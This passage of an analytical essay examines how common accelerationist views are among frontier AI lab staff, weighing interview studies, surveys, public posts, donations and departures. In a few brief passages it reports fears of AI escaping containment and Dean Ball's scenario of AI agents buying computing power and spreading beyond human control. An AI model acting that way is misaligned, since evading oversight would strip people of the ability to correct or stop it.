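| Much faster | 8.5% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 23.8% | 38.4% | 55.5% |

On the broader definition, accelerationists could be under a quarter of lab staff or more than half. A twofold difference in odds isn't extreme, since the odds of wanting faster AI differ by a factor of about seven between the researchers surveyed in 2023 and the American public in 2026, although part of that gap comes from the different questions and dates.

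## Surveys and interviews of lab staff themselves

A few researchers have questioned lab employees directly, which avoids guessing how much those employees differ from AI researchers elsewhere. None has published a usable figure for the share of staff who hold any of the three accelerationist positions. They asked mainly about risks, and most of the people they heard from were worried about them.

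The most detailed study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, which Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger published in March 2026. (Field also ran the survey in which about five industry respondents favoured rapid development.) The three invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 were research scientists at frontier labs, and four were research scientists who had left one. The other 14 were nine academics, three people at other companies and two at nonprofits.

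Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. People with that worry probably have reservations about building AI as fast as possible, though some may still want it soon.

### What the lab researchers said

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions about how AI might automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems and what could go wrong. None of the questions was about e/acc or how fast people wanted AI to advance. The topic closest to an accelerationist position was "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if AI crosses them. The study is therefore mainly evidence about opposition to rules and tools that could slow AI.

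Most of the paper's totals cover all 25 participants together, but we can work out minimums for the lab researchers. All but five participants put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, so at least six of the 11 current or former lab researchers did, including at least two of the seven current employees. The real numbers are probably higher, because Field, Douglas and Krueger write that the people with little concern were largely academics.

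Seventeen of the 25 transcripts include the fear that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. This is the study's closest evidence of views on pace. At least three of the 17 transcripts must come from current or former lab researchers. One current employee considered self-improving AI a kind of superset of the other worries because it would make AI better at everything at once. A former employee feared that the first organisation to automate AI research would gain permanent control over how AI develops.

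Participants were split on red lines, and several of the objections came from current and former lab employees. One current employee thought verifying that everyone obeyed them would be a nightmare. Another argued that any limit set today might soon look silly, and that by banning further progress "we may be actively harming ourselves". That is the most accelerationist remark the paper quotes from a lab researcher, yet the same person wanted rules that could change with the technology. A former employee also considered fixed limits too rigid and wanted adaptable governance.

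A survey that asked only whether people supported red lines would have counted both of them as opponents of regulation.

According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, such as making companies report how far they have automated their own research. The body of the paper reports that only five people clearly preferred transparency to fixed limits, often without being asked about it. Both can be true, since someone can favour transparency and fixed limits together. But the interviewers had no standard question about transparency, so "almost all" must rest on what people happened to bring up.

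The abstract and the body also give different counts of how many people expected companies to keep their best research systems increasingly to themselves. The count is 17 of 25 in the abstract, but in the body it is 10 of the 20 people with a clear answer, and six more gave mixed answers. The difference may come from how the researchers treated the mixed answers. For the paper's charts, they had Anthropic's model Claude sort the transcripts into categories, and Field alone developed the themes, so nobody measured how often a second person would have sorted the answers differently. The 20 who saw automation as a severe risk would still be a majority if a few answers were sorted differently.

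Seven employees are too few to estimate how common accelerationist views are, even if none of the seven held them. If 35 percent of a company's staff were accelerationists, a random sample of seven would include none about 5 percent of the time (0.65⁷). Finding none would therefore only make shares above roughly 35 percent unlikely. Adding the four former employees would lower that limit to about 24 percent, but people who have left a lab may well be more critical of it than those who stayed.

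Participants also generally said that the colleagues around them held similar views. These accounts are not reliable evidence about whole teams, because people tend to know colleagues who think as they do. The colleagues a safety researcher knows well, for example, are a poor sample of the sales department.

### The divide between labs and universities

All the participants at frontier labs said they regularly talked with colleagues about AI improving itself. One was impressed that their company's leaders raised worries about this themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student said anyone who raised it at a university risked looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

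Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher expected AI to start improving itself gradually rather than suddenly.

Field, Douglas and Krueger offer several explanations. Lab researchers have seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong, and one former employee thought this first-hand experience mattered most. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. Participants at the labs also said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. More sceptical participants said that labs have a reason to exaggerate because they need to please investors.

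All of these explanations concern what people think will happen. Someone who strongly believes in powerful AI may want it as soon as possible or dread it. One current employee defended the word "singularity" on the grounds that nobody can see what lies beyond a system that improves itself so quickly, which doesn't sound like support for acceleration. The divide therefore doesn't show that lab staff are more accelerationist than academics, though it suggests that they have thought more about what acceleration would involve.

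An employee who finds the idea of an intelligence explosion silly also has some reason to keep quiet if the lab's leaders encourage talk of it, just as a worried academic does at a university. Views may also vary by location. European participants, particularly from Germany and Britain, were more sceptical than those in Silicon Valley, although the researchers call their international evidence speculative. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a survey that covered only Californian offices could miss such a difference.

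### Who agreed to talk

Seven of the 25 participants had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement". Eight had taken part in workshops at major AI conferences. The last ten came through referrals from other participants and contacts from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers and paid for the study.

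People who know MATS researchers, or whose friends do, are probably more worried about AI than the average employee. The paper doesn't report how many of the 11 lab researchers came through these networks, and it could be anywhere from zero to ten. The table shows how much this could matter at an invented lab where a fifth of the staff have links to safety networks. In that group, 5 percent are accelerationists, compared with 25 percent of everyone else, so 21 percent of the whole staff are accelerationists.

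| Share of the sample with links to safety networks | Accelerationists we would expect in the sample |
|---|---|
| 20% (same as the staff) | 21% |
| 40% (10 of 25) | 17% |
| 91% (10 of 11) | 7% |

In the last row, the sample would contain a third as many accelerationists as the company does, even if everyone answered honestly.

The other two sources could have skewed the sample in the opposite direction. One of the workshops was about AI models that improve themselves without human supervision, and the literature search looked for people who had built new tools for automating research. Researchers who build such systems may favor speed more than most of their colleagues do. The interviewers also asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them, and deliberately included contrarians. This probably widened the range of opinions in the study, but it can't make the proportions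 match those at the labs.

Only 14 percent of the people invited agreed to an interview. A higher rate wouldn't have solved the problem, as an earlier survey illustrates. GovAI's *New Survey* reports that 51 of 92 people (55 percent) answered a questionnaire about what companies building artificial general intelligence should do. They rated 50 statements and broadly agreed on many safety practices. But the researchers had chosen the 92 as leading experts on AI safety and governance from labs, universities and civil society. People who think AI safety is a waste of time rarely become leading experts on it, so the survey would have found few accelerationists even if everyone had answered.

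### Asking staff about their worries

Other studies set out to collect employees' concerns, so they are a poor way to measure how many employees are unconcerned. The US State Department commissioned one of the earliest from Gladstone AI, then a four-person firm. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) presents the results and notes that its views are its authors' own and not the department's. It drew on conversations with more than 200 people, including researchers and executives at frontier labs, cybersecurity experts and national security officials from several countries, according to VentureBeat. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) adds that the lab employees came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic.

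One employee said that their lab was lax about safety because it didn't want to slow down its work on more powerful systems. Another feared that their lab couldn't contain a highly capable AI that tried to escape. If the first complaint was accurate, someone in charge at that lab put speed ahead of safety. The employee who made the complaint evidently didn't, so it is evidence of both accelerationist management and a dissenting employee.

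Gladstone had no way to estimate how many employees shared these worries. Jeremie Harris, who runs Gladstone, told Perrigo that the project had served as a clearing house for researchers who weren't convinced that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. Such a project will mostly attract people who are already worried. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes interviews about which risks kept people up at night, a question to which enthusiasts for faster AI would have little to say. Gladstone's report also states that "many" technical staff privately considered their labs' security inadequate, but gives no percentage.

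Gladstone also had policies to promote, including export controls and a new US agency to regulate AI (Claims Journal, *Government Commissioned Report*, 2024). That gave it a reason to print the employees' most alarming accounts, though it doesn't make those accounts false.

A newer anonymous online survey, which the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is running, could reach many more people. It covers employees at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The core part takes five minutes, and an optional second part takes ten. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it. AIWI promises to publish a report, but no results appear to be out yet.

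An anonymous survey has to keep out impostors without identifying respondents. AIWI plans to recruit through channels that give some indication of where people work, watch for odd patterns in how they move through the questionnaire, ask trivia that only insiders should know, and remove contradictory answers afterwards. A former employee or a well-informed friend could probably still pass. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but it also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean two different kinds of data, but a nervous employee could reasonably hesitate to take part.

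Respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for. This protects them, but if half leave the company blank, AIWI won't be able to say much about differences between labs. Because AIWI uses no cookies and doesn't record IP addresses, it would also have trouble spotting someone who answered twice, unless its recruitment channels give each person a unique link.

The bigger obstacle is that AIWI asks whether employees know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up and how companies deal with concerns, but lists no questions about the pace of AI or the e/acc movement. AIWI exists to help lab employees raise concerns and offers to put them in touch with lawyers, so people who already have a concern are the most likely to hear of the survey and to spend 15 minutes on it. It also campaigns against efforts to stop states from passing their own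 AI laws, which could put off employees who dislike such laws. Even from a large number of responses, we would learn mainly about the experiences of worried staff.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026), published in October 2026 by the marketing firm Movchan Agency, reports that 82 percent of the "AI workers" polled had kept quiet about a concern in a meeting because raising it felt risky, and that 72 percent would back a pause. If these figures described frontier labs, accelerationists would be a small minority there.

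But "AI workers" could mean anyone from an OpenAI researcher to a programmer adding a chatbot to a bank's website. To apply the results to the labs, we would need to know how many respondents worked at one and how the agency found them. If a tenth did, the overall figure of 72 percent in favour of a pause could include every lab employee in the sample (if 69 percent of the other respondents backed a pause) or none of them (if 80 percent did).

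The 82 percent also covers more than safety. The question was about concerns over "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the figure includes anyone who kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration. The agency, which published the poll to get attention, made its headline more striking by leaving out capability and accuracy.

### What a better survey would ask, and whom

A sound survey would start with a sampling frame, a list of everyone who could be chosen. The companies have the best lists, but employees might not trust a survey their employer helped run. Researchers could use LinkedIn profiles instead and ask people to confirm that they still work at the company. That check would be essential at OpenAI, where the July count of profiles was nearly twice the likely headcount. Researchers would then pick names at random within each company and type of job.

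Many of those people wouldn't reply. At the 15 percent response rate that AI Impacts achieved, 800 answers would take about 5,300 invitations, roughly the entire staff of Anthropic. If 20 percent of the people who replied were accelerationists, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3 to 88 percent, depending on the views of those who didn't reply. The researchers could narrow this range by choosing perhaps 200 non-respondents at random, offering them more money and phoning them personally. If their answers were similar to those of the first respondents, the missing replies would be much less of a worry.

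The pacing statement provides another way to check whether respondents are representative. About 10 percent of Anthropic's staff signed it, so about 10 percent of the company's respondents should report signing it. Suppose instead that 25 percent do, and that 20 percent of non-signers but no signers oppose tools for slowing AI. The raw result would be 15 percent opposed (0.75 × 20). Weighting signers and non-signers by their actual shares of the staff would raise it to 18 percent (0.9 × 20). This adjustment uses a known figure, but it corrects only for differences between signers and non-signers.

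Each of the three positions needs its own question. For the e/acc movement, researchers would only need to ask whether people consider themselves supporters, with an option for those who have never heard of it.

The question about pace is harder. The AI Impacts wording would allow a comparison with 2023, but people like Dean Ball, who expect a sharp acceleration and want a milder one, would have to answer "faster", so the survey should also ask how fast people expect AI to advance if nobody intervenes.

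To measure views on rules and tools, researchers could quote the request in *Pacing the Frontier* word for word and ask employees whether they support or oppose it. They would then learn what the employees who didn't sign think of it. A separate question should describe a specific law, including its audits and penalties.

### Letting people answer without revealing their views

Even an anonymous survey can't guarantee honest answers, and the answers that feel risky may have changed. When Field, Douglas and Krueger held their interviews in 2025, an employee might have hesitated to criticise a company for moving too fast. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace of development on 12 September 2026. An employee of one of those labs who wants faster development now disagrees with the company's public position, so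 a direct question could undercount accelerationists.

A list experiment avoids this problem by never asking anyone about a single statement. Researchers divide people at random into two groups. The first group sees four harmless statements, such as "I play a musical instrument" and "I have lived in more than two countries", and each person reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I want AI to advance faster than it does now". Someone in the second group who answers "three" doesn't reveal whether the sensitive statement is one of them.

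Because the groups are random, they should agree with about the same number of harmless statements. Any difference between their averages comes from the sensitive one:

share who hold the view = average of the second group − average of the first group

If the first group averages 2.10 and the second 2.30, the estimate is 0.20, or 20 percent.

The disadvantage is that musical instruments and foreign countries add a lot of noise. Suppose each group has 400 people and their answers have a standard deviation of one item, meaning that a typical answer is about one item away from the average. The margin of error is then

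1.96 × √(1²/400 + 1²/400) = 0.139

or about 14 percentage points. An estimate of 20 percent would mean anything from 6 to 34 percent. If the same 800 people answered a direct question and 20 percent said yes, the margin would be less than 3 points. The list experiment gives up most of that precision in exchange for privacy.

Larger groups help, but slowly. Choosing better harmless statements also helps. If the list includes both "I work best early in the morning" and "I work best late at night", most people will agree with exactly one of them, so the totals will vary less.

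| People in each group | Margin if the standard deviation is 1 | Margin if it is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 13.9 points | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 | 8.8 points | 6.1 points |
| 3,000 | 5.1 points | 3.5 points |

Testing all three accelerationist positions would take four groups, one for each sensitive statement and a shared comparison group that sees only the harmless statements. With 400 people per group, the researchers would need 1,600 respondents. At a 15 percent response rate, they would have to invite about 10,700 people, close to the combined staff of Anthropic and OpenAI.

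The method also works only if people count honestly and the sensitive statement doesn't change how they respond to the others. The list has to be varied enough that few people agree with everything on it, because someone in the second group who answers "five" reveals that they agree with the sensitive statement. And the method doesn't correct for employees who never open the survey.

A list experiment would be most useful alongside a direct question, to show whether many people are hiding their views. If 8 percent of staff said openly that they wanted faster AI and the list experiment gave an estimate of 20 percent, the 12-point gap could still be due to chance with 400 people in each group. An estimate of 40 percent would almost certainly mean that many employees were hiding their views.

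## What staff say in public

There are few clear public examples of lab employees who want faster AI. The best candidates are five people who have worked at OpenAI, and at least three signed the 2026 request for tools that could slow AI. Employees who warn against racing are easier to find, especially since September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist called "racing forward at all costs" absurd. But most staff post nothing about the pace of AI, and those who do post have reasons to exaggerate, joke or hold back, so public statements are weak evidence of how many employees hold each view.

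### Employees who sound like accelerationists

Roon, the OpenAI employee whose pseudonym appears on the pacing statement, is easy to misjudge from a single post. In early 2024 Roon wrote that AI was accelerating and that AGI would arrive even if Sam Altman and half of OpenAI's staff dropped dead. Roon argued that since nobody could change this, people should worry about things they could control, such as their marriages.

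Many readers were angry. In the replies that Mowshowitz's *read the roon* reproduces, the campaign group PauseAI pointed out that AGI needs large numbers of highly paid engineers and an intact supply chain for very complex hardware, so people could stop it by withholding either. Another critic, Tolga Bilge, agreed that OpenAI couldn't slow the field alone, because a less responsible company would take its place. He concluded that governments should step in, whereas Roon had made much the same prediction without treating it as a reason to act.

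Roon then rejected the e/acc label outright and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win", a common objection to e/acc's theory. Roon was generally optimistic about AI, but had also raised worries about particular releases with OpenAI's leaders, and later decided that each worry had been mistaken. Anyone who read only the first post would probably have counted Roon as an accelerationist, but the later posts suggest an optimist who thought AGI was coming anyway.

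People who think AI is inevitable may behave like accelerationists. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the company had largely started the race to build self-improving AI and had justified this by "a belief in its inevitability" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). If he is right, some employees are speeding up AI development while wishing it were slower.

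The table compares Roon with four other OpenAI employees whose words or actions suggest at least some sympathy with an accelerationist position.

| Employee | Identifies with e/acc? | Wants AI faster than now? | Opposes rules or tools that could slow AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will DePue | Probably did at one time, having designed its logo | Unknown | Unknown |
| Roon | No, according to Roon in 2024 | Unclear | Supports building tools |
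| Vie McCoy | Unclear, but addresses "my accelerationist followers" | Unclear | Supports building tools, opposes a permanent pause |
| Dean Ball | Unknown | Yes, but slower than he expects without intervention | Supports building tools |
| Lukasz Kaiser | Unknown | Unknown | Opposed SB 1047 |

None of the five is on record as holding all three positions. Ball, the only one who clearly wants AI to advance faster, also worries about where it could lead. In a September essay he described AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control. He wrote that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

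The table does not show that OpenAI has more accelerationists than other labs. Its staff may post more, and journalists and bloggers have watched them closely since the 2023 revolt. Five people are also about 0.1 percent of the 4,500 who worked there in March 2026.

### Employees who argue against racing

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at its current speed until AI systems were improving themselves. If so, the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones. He thought nobody was prepared for this and called for "extreme caution".

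Pachocki also doubted that any lab had solved monitoring or alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The phrase "for much longer" could still allow labs to continue at that speed for a while. He promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he wanted broader interventions too. He therefore clearly opposed racing, but did not call for an immediate halt.

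On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. It also announced that it had built an "automated research intern". This progress gives Pachocki good reason to worry, and running research at one lab doesn't give him control over the others, so his position need not be hypocritical.

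Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, was less certain. Two days after Pachocki's essay, he posted, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He added that he wasn't sure. The words "for the first time" suggest that years of rapid progress hadn't made him question the pace before. Other researchers who build more capable models may have been just as content with the pace without posting about it.

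Some Anthropic employees went much further. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Drake Thomas, who also works on safety there, promised that he and his colleagues were "actually just f**king scared".

Hubinger and Thomas chose careers in safety, so their fears are poor evidence of what colleagues in sales or engineering think. Pachocki's and Clark's statements are more surprising because their work is mainly about making AI more capable. But both hold senior positions, and ordinary researchers may have different views.

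### What the leaders say

The leaders of the main frontier labs were divided in September over a coordinated slowdown. Huamani (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported some form of slowdown. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, arguing that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace.

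Some leaders outside the main labs had doubts too. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted no new laws and thought market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but didn't want a handful of companies to control it.

Supporting a slowdown could also mean supporting only a modest one. Altman expected progress to remain rapid, only "slower than it otherwise could be". His position sounds close to Ball's.

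A chief executive's views may influence who joins a company and who feels comfortable there, but they are a weak guide to what employees think. The 62 signatories of the pacing statement from Meta included the company's chief scientist, despite Zuckerberg's opposition. In February 2026, Musk told xAI staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration" (Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026)), but in September he reposted Amodei's plan for slowing AI and wrote that "Dario is right".

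Musk may have changed his mind, or he may want the whole field to slow down while xAI moves faster than its rivals. Either way, his employees may not agree with him. Someone who joined xAI because of the February message could still want AI built as fast as possible.

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, complained that technology companies have often supported something in public while paying lobbyists to oppose it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states, including Massachusetts, to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. Any in-house lobbyists on such campaigns are also lab employees, and they may oppose these rules without posting about them.

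### Forty loud accounts in a company of 10,000

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of lab employees with "e/acc" in their profiles. A researcher could search X for the label, count the profiles that name each frontier lab as a current employer, and divide each count by that lab's headcount. This would miss people who don't name their employer, including most of those with pseudonymous accounts. It would also wrongly include people who have changed jobs or added the label as a joke.

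A count of all e/acc profiles, regardless of employer, would be much less useful. Roose notes that two of the label's most prominent supporters, Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, are investors. The New Atlantis reports that many technologists who took up e/acc have nothing to do with AI, and attributes its appeal partly to a wider resentment of public criticism of the technology industry. The movement could therefore be popular in Silicon Valley and still have very few members at the labs.

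You couldn't tell how common vocal employees' views are even from a perfect list of those employees. Suppose 40 people at a company of 10,000 campaign online for faster AI, each posting five times a day, while another 300 want a slower pace and each post once every 30 days. The first group writes 200 posts a day and the second averages 10, so about 95 percent of the posts come from accelerationists, who make up only 0.4 percent of the staff.

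The company could still have many more accelerationists who don't post. As with the letters, the total depends on what share of them speak up. If one in five accelerationists posts like this, they make up 2 percent of staff, but if only one in 100 does, they make up 40 percent.

The same calculation applies to employees who want AI to slow down. CNN reported that dozens of people in the AI industry publicly supported Coxon's warning. If 60 people did so, all of them at Anthropic or OpenAI, they would be about 0.4 percent of the two companies' 16,040 LinkedIn profiles. Coxon's post had more than 170 million views within ten days, but view counts don't measure how many of his colleagues agreed with him.

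Jokes make counting harder. Roose treats Altman's "you cannot outaccelerate me" as a joke, but a literal-minded researcher could record it as an endorsement of e/acc. Ignoring every joke would miss some sincere views, since some people use humour to express them. Two researchers could classify the posts separately and report how often they agreed. That would show how consistent their judgements were, though both could still misunderstand the same joke.

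First-hand impressions of the industry aren't much better evidence than counts of posts. One researcher who had recently left a lab told CNN that fears of catastrophe were a common subject at Silicon Valley parties, and that a majority of people there would admit some chance of AI killing everyone. But Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, quoting a Wall Street Journal essay, reports that Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist at Microsoft, often hears AI researchers at dinners and parties suggest that humans should get out of the way and let AI replace them.

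Both may be describing their own circles accurately. Lanier thinks that few people believe humanity should step aside, but that these few hold very influential positions. That belief is also more extreme than any of the three accelerationist positions. For example, an engineer could want faster AI because it might cure cancer and still be horrified by the idea of replacing humanity.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements

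OpenAI used to threaten departing employees' shares unless they promised not to criticise the company, as Saunders and Kokotajlo complained in 2024. AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* reports that Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth.

Kokotajlo described his refusal on the online forum LessWrong, and in May 2024 Vox reported the terms. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Within days, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard departure papers and released most former employees from it.

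Until then, the agreements may have silenced many people. AIWI cites a LessWrong post saying that more than 500 former employees were under such agreements. OpenAI had 770 staff in late 2023. If a tenth of those 500 had wanted to complain publicly about the pace of AI, the debate was missing 50 critics, nearly four times the number who signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024.

The agreements banned former employees from criticising OpenAI, whether they thought it was reckless or thought it wasted too much time on safety tests. But those who were pleased with OpenAI's speed could say so freely, and most of the former employees who later criticised it in public were worried about safety. The agreements therefore probably hid cautious views more often than accelerationist ones, and made former staff look more comfortable with OpenAI's pace than they were.

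We can learn less from OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements about people who still worked there, since the company asked for them only when someone left. Current employees had more ordinary reasons to be careful, such as wanting to keep their jobs.

### Why staff still keep quiet

Some companies have closely monitored what their employees reveal. xAI asked Benjamin De Kraker to delete a post that ranked AI systems for coding and mentioned its unreleased Grok 3 model, whose existence Musk had already publicly acknowledged. De Kraker resigned (Windows Central's *Elon Musk says it's "weird"*). His post wasn't about the speed of AI, but a colleague who heard what happened might reasonably have decided not to post about work at all.

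Safety complaints may carry a bigger risk. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, claims in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025 for repeatedly raising concerns about its Grok chatbot. He says it fired him shortly before he was due to present those concerns to its leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). His claim could discourage other employees from raising concerns, whether or not he wins.

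Speaking anonymously isn't completely safe either. AIWI reports that OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees could have seen information that appeared in the press. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised concerns anonymously through journalists, including six involving OpenAI and five involving xAI. But it was looking for safety concerns, so its list wouldn't have included an employee who complained to a journalist that safety reviews were too slow.

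Senior staff may also soften what they say. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He had just resigned in protest and may have remembered the most alarming conversations best. Still, if he is right, counting public statements would understate how worried these people are.

Private arguments occasionally become public. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, used internal Slack messages to describe a dispute that outsiders would probably have missed. On the same day, Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a revolt at their companies. The title calls the revolt "grassroots", but if elite researchers are leading it, we can't assume that recruiters and account managers have joined them. Parekh relays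 that some of the debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI is about whether to train new frontier models at all, which goes well beyond what either company has asked for.

Employees who own shares in their company have a financial reason to distort their views. Anthropic and OpenAI have both been preparing for stock market listings that could break records, although OpenAI has postponed its own while it works on safety (Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). An employee might keep quiet about a danger that could frighten investors, or exaggerate it to make the company's models sound powerful.

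Thomas denied that his warnings were marketing. He wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1 percent better chance of surviving AI, and that he expected a great many colleagues would do the same. He may well mean it, but his willingness can't be tested because no one can make that trade. His guess about his colleagues is also weaker evidence than their own answers would be.

Staff told CNN that they felt they had to speak up now because they expected to lose bargaining power once AI could do more of their work. Some of the increase in public criticism may therefore come from people who had been worried for years rather than from people who had only recently become worried.

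### Pressure on accelerationists

Employees who want faster AI may have had their own reasons to keep quiet since the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. They might not want to annoy a manager or seem callous to frightened colleagues, though there is no well-documented case of a lab punishing someone for expressing this view.

Accelerationists have powerful allies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and Zuckerberg and Huang argued against a coordinated slowdown. An accelerationist who felt unwelcome at Anthropic could presumably look for work at Meta, whose chief executive opposes such a slowdown.

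Comparing what employees posted before and after 12 September could help to detect this pressure. If posts in favour of faster AI fell sharply at the four labs but not at Meta, some employees at the four labs had probably either changed their minds or become more careful. If staff kept arguing for speed under pseudonyms but stopped under their real names, fear of disapproval would be a more likely reason than a change of mind.

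## Hiring, departures and political donations

Sixteen OpenAI employees donated to the 2026 congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote an AI safety law. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $12.5 million to a group that spent millions to defeat him. Published breakdowns of federal records list no other OpenAI employee as a donor to that group.

Donating takes money and posting usually doesn't, so a donation is better evidence of what someone wants. Donations are mainly evidence about one of the three accelerationist positions, opposition to rules and tools that could slow AI, because the groups receiving the money disagree about regulation. But fewer than 1 percent of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic gave to Bores. Hiring and departures are even weaker evidence, because they can change how common accelerationist views are at a company but don't show how common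 those views were to begin with.

### Hiring "true believers"

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from about January 2025, claims that some people at AI labs want to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical. Its author, a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade, makes the remark in half a sentence, names no lab and gives no example. Staff at several labs told him they agreed with the essay's main argument, but that argument is that AI researchers have unusual power over their employers, so they may not have been agreeing with this remark. Justin Murphy also gave no evidence for his comment that Sam Altman filtered out people who weren't aligned with him. Screening is plausible, but neither remark shows how often it happens.

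Employees can also believe in their lab's mission without wanting to build AI quickly. Someone at Anthropic who believes in its mission might think that AI could kill everyone and that only a careful company should build it. OpenAI's stated mission is to develop artificial general intelligence in a way that "benefits all of humanity". Someone who wants that technology next year and someone who wants ten years of testing first could both sincerely support that mission.

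Job advertisements are also weak evidence of what employees believe. "We move fast" could mean that a company releases products quickly, not that it wants the whole field to speed up. Managers and recruiters write the advertisements, so the wording shows what kind of applicant they want rather than what the people they hire think.

High pay and interesting problems also attract applicants, whatever their views on AI. The Brookings essay puts pay for standout researchers at $5 million a year or more, and describes work on clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Suppose 20 percent of qualified people want faster AI, and an advertisement that stresses speed makes them twice as likely as others to apply. They would then make up 33 percent of applicants. If pay mattered much more than the advertisement's message, and they were only 1.2 times as likely to apply, they would make up 23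 percent.

Labs have less room to screen for belief when few people can do the job. An accomplished AI technologist once told the essay's author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number has since grown, but a company that rejected half of such a small group for their opinions would hurt itself badly. It could be much pickier about recruiters and account managers. So if labs do screen for enthusiasm, the effect may be strongest among staff who don't build the models.

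Candidates can fake enthusiasm in an interview, and people who arrive without strong opinions may pick them up at work. In Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo warned of groupthink. He said that the majority and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable at a company, so it was unsurprising when companies concluded that humanity would benefit if they won the race. If he is right, a lab could end up with many accelerationists without selecting for them in hiring.

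### The safety researchers who left OpenAI

Kokotajlo also estimated that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. This is a former employee's estimate, not a company figure, but Goldman names eight people who had left, in addition to Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had resigned in May.

The 14 departures were nearly half of the safety group's 30 members but about 1 percent of OpenAI's staff, which was roughly 1,400 at the time. The 30 weren't the only cautious employees, since an engineer or a lawyer can want slower AI without working on safety.

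Researchers had various reasons for leaving. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", which is close to a complaint about pace. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who left the same month, suggested that the company was sowing divisions among its staff, according to Fortune (2024). Kokotajlo described people "individually giving up", but he couldn't speak for all of them and had friends who stayed and kept working on safety. Mission Local reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in July 2026 over the company's contract with the Pentagon, a reason for leaving that an accelerationist could share.

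At least six of the ten former OpenAI employees Goldman names went to Anthropic, a competitor. *Trio of OpenAI Leaders Depart, Take Leave of Absence*, by Palazzolo, Victor and Efrati, reports that OpenAI co-founder John Schulman moved there. Campaign finance records compiled by Transformer list Anthropic as the employer of Leike, Steven Bills, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato and Jan Kirchner.

These moves made OpenAI slightly less cautious and Anthropic slightly more cautious, but didn't change the share of cautious people across the two companies combined. Someone who watched only OpenAI in 2024 might have concluded that accelerationists were taking over the industry.

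### Jacob Coxon's resignation

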